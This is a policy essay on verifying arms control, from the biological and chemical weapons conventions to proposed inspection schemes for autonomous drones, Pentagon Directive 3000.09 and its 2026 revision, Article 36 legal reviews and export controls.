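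Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests two further motives. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and Nixon's announcement encouraged those countries to think the weapons were not worth having. That message was misleading, because secret American trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. Nixon also faced heavy criticism for the use of herbicides such as Agent Orange in Vietnam. These motives fit the review's conclusion. A country with nuclear weapons lost little by giving up germs, and gained if others gave them up too.

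Nixon also helped by separating biological weapons from chemical ones. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he dropped the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and ordered officials to treat the two separately. He could then abandon the biological programme while keeping the chemical one, renouncing only the first use of chemical weapons. The Army would probably have fought much harder against a single policy that covered both.

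Nixon wanted other countries to follow. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he endorsed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported. He also expected some governments to cheat. In a written statement, Nixon (1969) promised that the United States would not be vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. American intelligence did so, but took another twenty years to grasp the size of the Soviet programme.

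### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them in war. Whether something is banned therefore depends on its purpose rather than on what it is made of.

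The drafters had good reasons not to list forbidden microbes. A list would have stopped vaccine research, and it would have missed any microbe discovered or altered later. The words "types" and "quantities" also tie the test partly to things that can be measured. A laboratory that tests vaccines may need a few grams of anthrax, but it has no use for a tonne of dried spores. The test works less well for small amounts. To find out whether a gas mask stops anthrax, a defensive laboratory may have to make a small cloud of it, which is also how it would begin to design a weapon.

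The laser protocol instead applies to weapons based on their design, and the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons applies to systems based on what they can do. Unlike the laser protocol, the biological convention also forbids development and production, but it has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

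### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government was one of the three that received other states' ratifications of the ban. From the early 1970s it hid much of its biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak and raised the matter the following year, but it had no right to send inspectors, and some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The programme's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme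 had existed and that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

American scientists visited the city that year and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on the day of the leak. They could still trace the outbreak to the facility thirteen years later, even though officials had confiscated hospital records. Inspectors touring Biopreparat's laboratories in the 1970s might well have seen only vaccine research, but inspectors with a right to investigate a suspicious outbreak would probably have exposed the violation within months.

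Distrust was another reason for the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon had kept his word, but the treaty gave him no way to prove it.

During the 1990s the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no formal verification, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons for the failure: private industry has a stake alongside governments, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the research has both civilian and military uses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds ordinary political disputes, including those over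 commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. All of these obstacles also apply to drones.

### How the chemical treaty checks purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, also defines weapons by their intended use. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted uses and holds only types and quantities consistent with those uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War but is now used to make plastics, so a ban on the chemical itself would have closed factories.

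Unlike the biological weapons ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations and routine inspections. Parties must declare their weapons, their former weapons plants and much of their civilian production of risky chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then check the declarations against the equipment, the records and sometimes samples. They can do this without knowing what a factory's manager intends. If a plant made 500 tonnes of a chemical but can account for only 450, they can ask the manager to explain the difference.

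Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated so many weapons under inspection, but this total includes only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stock, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017.

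Any party to the treaty that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that party's territory at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that nobody has ever used this power. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament, observes that governments do not demand such inspections when a great power backs the suspect, as Russia backed Syria. The centre concludes that a future treaty on AI should trigger inspections automatically when monitoring data look wrong, so that no government has to make the accusation.

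Inspection is unusual in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. However, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists several bans that states regularly respect without any checks, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Armies had little to gain by breaking those bans, and checks matter more when cheating would bring an advantage.

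### When the risk of detection is enough

In a simple model, two states each decide whether to build a weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for state A and then for state B.

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by building whatever B does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if B abstains and 1 rather than 0 if B builds. B reasons in the same way, so both build and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both abstained. Promises don't help, because each state does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does.

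Now suppose that inspectors catch a lone builder with probability *q*, and being caught lowers its payoff by *L*, perhaps through sanctions or lost allies. If the other state abstains, a state can expect 4 − *qL* from building and 3 from abstaining, so abstaining is better when *qL* is greater than 1. If *L* is 2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats. With a 75% chance of detection, the lone builder expects 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement.

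Inspection can work without being perfect. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that the risk of exposure would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits".

But mutual building is also stable. If B is already building, A still gets 0 by abstaining and 1 by building, and nobody punishes A for doing what B does. So each state will abstain only if it believes the other probably will too. If A puts that probability at *p*, abstaining is worth 3*p* and building is worth *p*(4 − *qL*) + (1 − *p*). Abstaining is better when *p* is greater than 1/(*qL*). With *L* at 2, A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will abstain if the chance of detection is 75%, and more than half sure if detection is certain. Better inspection lets states cooperate with less trust. But Soviet officials who assumed that the Americans were cheating put *p* close to zero,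 and no realistic inspection system would have been enough for them.

Nixon's decision doesn't fit the numbers in the table, where a state that gives up its weapons alone risks getting 0. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so a state would gain almost nothing by being the only one to build them. Armies are unlikely to think the same of autonomous drones after watching them fly through jamming in Ukraine.

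The model also leaves out timing. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who considered verification effective if it could "detect such violation in time to respond effectively". If a state learns about its rival's weapons only after losing a war to them, *q* may be 1, but *L* is probably close to zero.

### Why autonomy is harder to inspect than germs

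Gubrud and Altmann point out that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector can see that a vehicle has a gun and no seat. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, still considers such a ban the best option for international security but accepts that it is too late, because about 40 countries had armed drones by then and would not give them up.

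A ban on autonomy alone would prohibit a drone from attacking autonomously but allow the same drone to attack under human control. The difference may be only a software setting, which anyone with access to the drone can change after the inspectors leave. Altmann therefore considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty also had to tell apart weapons that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how they distinguished the forbidden Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off, which differed because the warheads did. A machine's permission to attack gives off nothing that an instrument could measure. A secret biological weapons plant is also easier to detect than a secret autonomous mode, because the plant needs tanks, dryers and stocks of spores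 and the mode needs only a file.

Gubrud and Altmann had one reason for optimism in 2013. They expected that armies would have to test autonomous weapons on a large scale before relying on them, and could hardly hide such tests. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument. Russia appears to be testing its V2U drones in combat, in full view of its enemy, yet specialists who examine the wrecks still disagree about how autonomous the drones are.

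### Proof that a person ordered the attack

Because nobody can prove that the forbidden software is absent, Gubrud and Altmann propose that armies prove that a person was present. Every attack with a remotely operated weapon would leave a sealed record, and an international organisation would check some of the records later. The scheme, with the refinements that Altmann published in 2024, works as follows:

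1. The control console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls and each command. The operator and the commander identify themselves with physical keys that carry personal codes.
2. The army keeps the part of the record from just before the choice of target until just after the order to attack. Nobody outside sees it at this stage.
3. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a seal. The most common method reduces the whole Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing one letter of the book produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text.
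4. A "glass box" at the console stores the hash and the time. The name refers to its open design, which lets every party see how it works.
5. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. The order has to come before the shot.
6. Inspectors collect the hashes during regular visits or over a secure link. Months later, they can ask for the full record of an attack, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious, and compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record.

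The best feature of this scheme is that it reverses the burden of proof. If a registered drone has attacked something, its owner's failure to produce a matching record is a violation, so inspectors do not have to find hidden software. The scheme resembles the investigation in Sverdlovsk, which started from an event rather than a search for bad intentions. It is also cheap, because armies already record most remotely controlled attacks.

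Altmann suggests that it might count as suspicious if a weapon reacts faster than a person could, or if a swarm splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could handle. The treaty would require a person to select each target, so it would ban machine communities except for close-in defence against incoming missiles and shells.

A hash proves that nobody changed a record, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. A dishonest army could let software choose the target and have a soldier press the button every time, and the record would show a person operating the control. It could also feed the console false video, or keep some drones without glass boxes and deny owning them. Altmann acknowledges that researchers have not yet studied cheating systematically.

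Small drones that explode on impact are another problem because they destroy the second glass box. Altmann would have them send their data to the console just before the attack, but jamming often cuts the link at that moment. A treaty could solve this, and keep lock-on legal, by treating the operator's marking of the target as the order to attack, since the link still works then.

The number of weapons is a harder problem. The scheme requires every remotely operated weapon to be registered. That was reasonable in 2013, when a few air forces flew expensive drones from permanent bases. Russia now launches cheap drones such as the Molniya by the thousand. Few armies would fit a tamper-proof recorder to each one, and inspectors could not visit every dugout from which soldiers fly them.

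### Testing the controls

Gubrud and Altmann also propose standards for the console, because a sealed record is of little use if the operator's consent is a formality. When the screen shows several possible targets, the operator would have to select one with an unmistakable action, then take a second action to attack it. The treaty could prohibit control through a brain implant, because it would be unclear what counted as a decision. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's identification, and would otherwise have to hold fire.

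Inspectors could test much of this on a simulated mission. They could try to attack without selecting a target, or to approve ten targets with one press, and see whether the console blocks them. They could also measure how long each target stays on the screen before the operator has to respond. These tests would catch consoles that make careful judgement impossible, the danger researchers at SIPRI have described. Armies would have less to hide in the console than in their targeting software, since showing that an attack requires two actions would reveal few secrets.

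However, the test covers only the console, not what the drone does when nobody is connected to it. The identification rule may also be too strict for today's armies, whose operators increasingly look at targets that software has picked out.

### Inspecting code and logs

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect a drone without examining all of its software. He would divide its systems into two kinds of zone. The weapon release system would be a "verification zone", whose code and wiring inspectors could examine. Everything secret would go into "quarantine zones", which inspectors could not enter and would have to assume contain AI. They would then trace where the command to fire can come from. The drone would fail if the command can come from a quarantine zone and pass if it can come only from a person's controls, regardless of what else the drone contains.

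A software gate between the zones could let a navigation AI pass coordinates to the weapon system but not the order to fire. This would spare an army from revealing its best algorithms. Mittelsteadt concedes that present weapons are too interconnected for such a gate, so engineers would have to design new ones with inspection in mind. The gate also suits a large drone that releases missiles better than a small one that attacks by flying into its target, because the small drone's navigation system is the weapon and there is no separate trigger to inspect.

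The inspectors would leave with a hash of the approved code and would use it to detect any change on a later visit. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that regularly computes and broadcasts the hash, and a sensor that picks up the faint radiation a computer emits as it runs. But armies in Ukraine update their drones constantly, often for innocent reasons, and every update changes the hash. Inspectors would either have to approve each update or get used to ignoring changed hashes. Broadcasting can also reveal a drone's position.

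In 2026, researchers suggested ways to reduce the burden. Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree in advance which code, training data and logs they will share, with technical protections for the rest. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research includes automated reviewers, AI systems that would read all of an organisation's code and report only violations. For weapons, such reviewers might let inspectors check frequent updates without seeing them. An army that wanted to cheat would try to exploit the two difficulties Scher notes: ensuring that the reviewer receives the code engineers really use, and ensuring that nobody can trick it.

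Scher also proposes methods that rely on people, such as paying and protecting whistleblowers and having inspectors interview researchers, which the chemical treaty already allows. These methods seem underrated, given that a defector did more than satellites to expose the Soviet programme. An inspector could easily miss an autonomous mode, but the team that wrote it, the soldiers who trained with it and the officer who ordered it would probably know about it.

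The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the customer inspects the weapons. African governments would require arms suppliers to declare a weapon's autonomous functions, give access to test evidence and submit to checks at delivery and after every update. If the claims proved false, the buyer could suspend the contract. One study counted 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and nineteen African countries had acquired between 2000 and 2024. Secrecy is less of an obstacle because a supplier who wants the sale has a reason to disclose this information. The checks protect buyers from being misled, but a government that wants its drones to choose their own targets will not ask for them, and countries that make their own drones have no supplier to question.

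### Monitoring chips

Recent writing on AI treaties focuses on computer chips, which are physical and can be counted by inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000, to be kept in a monitored building. They think this is practical because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Monitoring them would still depend on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, and seven include on-site inspectors.

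Drones are a poor fit for this approach. Computers small enough for a cheap drone can already run target-finding software, and engineers can train that software on far fewer chips than a leading AI company uses. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power tracks danger more closely in military AI than elsewhere, and want researchers to test this. They may be right about systems that plan campaigns or advise generals, but the idea seems hard to apply to a drone like the Molniya. Looking for AI chips inside the drone doesn't help much either. Mittelsteadt, who proposed this as a first check, warned that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. Chip export restrictions are a separate matter, because they aim to keep chips away from a country, not to find out how it uses them.

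Researchers have also proposed sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks its instructions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests, "more speculatively", that such chips could confirm which limits on behaviour engineers have programmed into a military drone. This is the only proposal that would let an inspector determine whether a particular drone can attack by itself, but it is also the furthest from existing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Even a chip that counts its own calculations would take up to four years to develop and four more to spread widely.

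### Secrecy and punishment

Armies would resist most of these checks because the information that reassures a rival could also help that rival fight them. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell an explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on the number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

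Daley thinks AI makes the problem of inspection worse. An analyst with good software can infer a great deal from data that look harmless, so the inspected state releases less, and the other side becomes more suspicious and asks for more. Attack records would show how good a drone's camera is, how many operators there are and how quickly they react. Altmann proposes that the army at first release only hashes of its records, and release the records themselves only when they no longer matter, perhaps a year later. That is a good answer for a short war, but Russia and Ukraine have been fighting since 2022, and in a war that long a year-old record could still help the enemy.

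The difficulty of punishing violators may be an even bigger weakness. In the model, detection deters only if it leads to a loss, and a government that is fighting for its survival or already under heavy sanctions has little left to lose. If inspectors proved that a Russian drone had chosen its own target, it is not obvious what further penalty Russia would face. Few governments would want to punish Ukraine for the same thing. Both countries are already building these weapons, and in the model neither has a reason to stop first.

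Retaliation could replace punishment in some cases. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a state could switch off the checks on its drones at any moment, but argues that the arrangement could still hold if the other side can respond in kind. In the model, a cheat's payoff falls from 4 to 1 if its rival starts building at once. With a loss of 3, a one-in-three chance of detection would be just enough to make cheating pointless. The rival could respond quickly because it would need only a software update of its own. But it would have to write and test that update beforehand, and other states could not distinguish this precaution from preparation to cheat.

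The sealed records have better prospects among armies that are not at war and already claim to keep a person in control. Altmann suggests that these armies could start before any treaty exists, by giving hashes of their records to an intermediary they all trust. An army accused of letting a drone choose its own target could then release the record of that attack, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it.

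## The Pentagon's rules for approving autonomous weapons

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, but since 2012 it has required senior Pentagon officials to approve many of them before full development begins and again before troops use them. The rule, an internal order called Directive 3000.09, covers design and development, which the Geneva negotiators dropped from their text. The officials who apply it can also read all the software and question the people who wrote it, which foreign inspectors probably never could.

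The drawback is that the department supervises itself. It has not disclosed whether it has ever approved or refused a particular weapon under the directive, and its second-in-command can waive the review. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days.

### Legal review under Article 36

Most states have a related duty under a treaty. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to conduct a legal review of whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies from the moment a state studies the weapon, so a government should consult its lawyers before a drone goes into production.

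More than 170 states, including Britain, China and Russia, are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. American forces have still reviewed their weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

Article 36 lets each state decide who carries out the review, and it does not require states to publish the result or even confirm that a review took place. Researchers know of a regular review procedure in only a small minority of the parties, and those states seldom publish their conclusions. Russia, for example, had a duty to review the V2U, the drone that apparently chooses its own targets, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

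A legal review also applies only existing law. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that lasers were lawful as weapons against people, seven years before states banned blinding lasers. The lawyers may well have been right about the law at the time. Similarly, a drone that hunts for artillery would probably pass review under today's law, perhaps on condition that commanders use it only where there are few civilians.

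### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress. The directive bans no weapons, not even those that target people. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a widespread belief, even inside the department, that it bans some.

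The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained in Geneva that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable for weapons as different as a ship's gun and a drone, but it gives a reviewer little to measure. Requiring judgment is also weaker than requiring control, because an officer who studies an area, sets the hours and launches a group of drones has exercised judgment even if nobody can stop the drones afterwards.

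Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input before continuing. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". This matters for groups because forty drones that each follow simple rules can together behave in ways that no single drone does when tested alone.

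Three officials must approve a weapon before what the directive calls formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for the risk to people and things other than the target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. At that stage, the officials need test results rather than test plans, and a completed legal review.

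Formal development begins only after engineers finish a preliminary design, so a laboratory can write targeting software and fly early prototypes without the three officials' approval. Article 36 would apply from the start. But the army can't avoid the second approval, for fielding, by calling a weapon a prototype, because "fielding" includes any operational use.

### Taking a drone group through the procedure

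Suppose the Army wants forty drones that can find and destroy enemy artillery behind a front where radio signals are jammed. Ten carry cameras and thirty carry explosives. The drones share what they detect, and the nearest armed one attacks. Whether they need senior approval depends mostly on the job the Army gives them.

| Job | Senior review |
|---|---|
| An officer picks out one artillery battery and the drones divide its guns among themselves | Not required |
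| The drones protect a base from a mass attack by enemy drones, and an operator can step in | Not required |
| They protect uncrewed boats or vehicles from enemy equipment, and an operator can step in | Not required |
| They disable enemy equipment with non-lethal means such as jamming | Not required |
| They search an area for any artillery | Required twice |
| They search an area for soldiers | Required twice |

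The first job counts as semi-autonomous because a person has selected a specific group of targets. The Geneva report makes nearly the same exception, and both exceptions are weak if the targets move away during the flight.

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles matters most for machine communities, because it lets machines defend other machines without senior approval. The exemption for defending bases and crewed ships covers only attacks that leave very little time to react or that threaten to overwhelm the defences. The directive sets no such limit on defending uncrewed vehicles. So the forty drones could probably attack a truck that threatened one of them, provided an operator was supervising. The target has to be equipment, but a truck usually has a driver, who could be killed in the attack.

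The exemptions also depend on how the Army intends to use a system, whereas the Geneva definition depends on what the system can do. If the Army plans to use the drones' search mode even occasionally, it needs approval. If it declares that it will use them only against batteries an officer has picked out, the directive's flow chart exempts them from review, even though their software still has the search mode. The department should record that decision in writing, and a commander who later wanted to use the search mode would need specific approval. These safeguards work only if people inside the department enforce them.

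A group of drones that did go to review could be rejected because of what it does when jamming cuts its link to the operator. It can't ask for input, so it would have to stop when it reached the edge of its area or ran out of time. The Army could meet this requirement with a map boundary and a timer. But the directive doesn't limit the size of the area or the length of time, and a commander might intend the drones to search 500 square kilometres for a whole day. The three officials could still refuse approval, though their only justification would be the word "appropriate".

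The Army needs a new review if it substantially changes an approved system's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets. Adding trucks to the list of targets would probably count as a substantial change, but retraining the software on better pictures of the same guns might not, even if it changed which objects the drones attacked. A working group of officials can advise on whether a system needs a review, but only if someone asks.

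The software that joins the drones together might escape review, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That seems right for groups, because otherwise a military service could buy the coordinating program as ordinary software and connect it to drones that are each classified as semi-autonomous.

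### The waiver

If the forty drones need a review, the Army has one more way to avoid it. Any of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive both approvals "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for the waiver or require anyone to announce it. However, the waiver applies only to the senior review, and other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review of the weapon.

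A war in which the enemy jams every radio link would clearly count as urgent need, and it is also when an army most wants drones that choose their own targets, as in Ukraine. So the senior review is most likely to be waived just when commanders have the strongest reason to take risks with these weapons. The department could answer that soldiers who need a defence this week should not have to wait for three busy officials. That is a good argument for a sixty-day waiver, but a much weaker one for a waiver with no time limit.

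### Has the department ever refused a weapon?

No approval or refusal is publicly known. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told a reporter that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) gave two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review or that the department had waived the review.

A third possible explanation is that program managers believed the directive banned such weapons, or dreaded the paperwork, and so may have kept a person in charge of choosing targets so that the directive would not apply. If so, it restrained the services without anyone having to refuse a request. The 2019 statement is as consistent with this explanation as with the other two.

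The department has since said less about its reviews. After the 2023 revision, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official gave campaigners the same answer at a briefing that January, and complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs a review. Later that year the department launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones. Bajak (2023) expected it to speed up decisions on lethal autonomy, but the policy of not commenting would keep those decisions from the public too.

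Recent defence laws require the department to tell the armed services committees when it changes the directive, and to report periodically on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. As long as the reports are complete, Congress should be able to see more than the public, including whether the department has approved a weapon.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2026

The 2023 revision changed less than its critics feared. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the aim was clearer language. The Arms Control Association thought the new text was meant to make development easier. Clearer language could do that, because a service is more likely to propose an autonomous weapon once it understands that the directive allows one.

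The next revision of the directive may go further. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the department accept "any lawful use" of it, a demand that led to the dispute with Anthropic. On 5 June President Trump gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version.

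The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, gives only a rough idea of what the president wants. It does not mention the standard of human judgment, the senior review or the waiver, but it calls for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official who wanted to move quickly could easily count two rounds of senior approval among those barriers. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of the previous administration's safeguards.

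But the memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a group of drones that is out of radio contact. The words "as needed" probably allow a less strict reading.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, their allies or local civilians. An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could try to provoke such a dispute by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. Gallego's argument may persuade officers who care little about arms control, because he presents the review as a way to protect American power.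 He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these weapons, has any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a narrower revision that would update the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rule was being revised, the department began to reorganise the people who buy and use drones. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare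 Command*).

Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to discuss the Autonomous Warfare Command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Many of these will be remotely piloted, so the mission requires less autonomy than the command's name suggests.

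A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo adds that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could use this delegation to give the command's staff much of its work before Congress approved the command, though he could not create the whole command this way.

The command would be subject to Directive 3000.09, which covers the entire department, and its commander would have to use each weapon as its approval allowed. But Hegseth also wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service, which could include buying weapons. The directive requires the services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to have lawyers review new weapons and to submit them for senior approval. The new command is not among them, so a revised directive should add it. The larger concern is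 that an organisation created to field drones quickly would decide, at least at first, which of its own drones needed a review.

### Bills in Congress

A law could fix the directive's main weakness, which is that the department can rewrite it without Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons. Both chambers would still have to pass them, and the president would have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

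If Congress copied the directive into a statute, the undefined standard, the exemptions and the open-ended waiver would become law too. A short law that limited waivers to a fixed period and required the department to tell Congress about each one would probably do more. The Army could still build the forty drones, but Congress would know that it had skipped the review.

### What Britain, China and Russia require

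Other military powers also promise some human role, in similarly loose terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three formulas used by Australia's partners, including the American one. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British armed forces have a standing procedure for Article 36 reviews. A British definition from 2011 limited the word "autonomous" to machines that could understand a commander's broader intent, which would have excluded every drone now flying in Ukraine.

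China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the weapons of concern have five features: they are lethal, they work without any human intervention, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with a timer or an off switch lacks one of these features, so China could call for a ban on weapons with all five and still build almost anything. Russia, as it did in the Geneva talks, leaves each state to decide what form human control takes. Neither government has published a procedure as detailed as the American Directive 3000.09, which is unusual in giving outsiders enough detail to find its gaps.

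### Review instead of a ban

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made the best-known case for review in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that autonomy would arrive in small steps, with no obvious point at which a ban could draw the line. They also argued that a ban might rule out weapons that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and that the states most interested in the weapons would ignore it. They wanted the United States to develop its own standards under existing law, explain them in public and persuade its allies to adopt them, until everyone expected responsible armies to follow them.

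Events have supported much of this. Weapons in Ukraine gained autonomy one fix at a time, and the main military powers have resisted a treaty. Review also lets officials take better account of context, since they can approve a weapon for the open sea and refuse it for a city. A government can start reviewing weapons without waiting for its rivals.

Anderson and Waxman's case depends on openness, though, and the department publishes its approval procedure but keeps its decisions secret. Allies can copy the text of Directive 3000.09, but they can't learn from it what level of human judgment American officials have accepted or rejected in practice, so standards can hardly spread by example.

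The officials who conduct the review work for the department that wants the weapons. They can refuse a badly designed drone, because unreliable weapons endanger American soldiers, but they have much less reason to refuse one that works well, even if it would push rivals into building their own. Neither the directive nor a legal review under Article 36 addresses whether the world would be better off if no army had the weapon. States that want to stop machine communities from spreading would have to settle that question in a treaty.

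The review also does not reassure anyone abroad. A Chinese general has no way of knowing whether the three officials refused the forty drones, approved them or never saw them, so he has to plan for them. The department could at least publish how many weapons it reviews, approves, refuses and exempts by waiver each year, which would not reveal how any of them works.

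## Export controls on drones, chips and software

Export controls require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. They can deny a foreign army some of what it needs to build autonomous weapons, or make those things slower and more expensive to get, but they do not forbid the army to build the weapons. They also do not need the consent of the target country, so the United States and its allies can use them against Russia's drone programme while Russia resists a treaty in Geneva.

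Export controls work best on things that are large, expensive and made by few companies, such as data centres full of advanced AI chips. The small computers that guide drones are cheap and widely sold, and much of the software is free. Western governments cut off sales to Russia when it invaded Ukraine. More than four years later, Russia still obtains these computers, though it pays more than other buyers do for many controlled goods.

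### How a licence works

An official deciding on a licence can consider what the item is, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it. The destination alone can determine whether a licence is needed. An American company can usually sell an ordinary memory chip to a customer in China without one, but needs a licence to sell the same chip to Russia.

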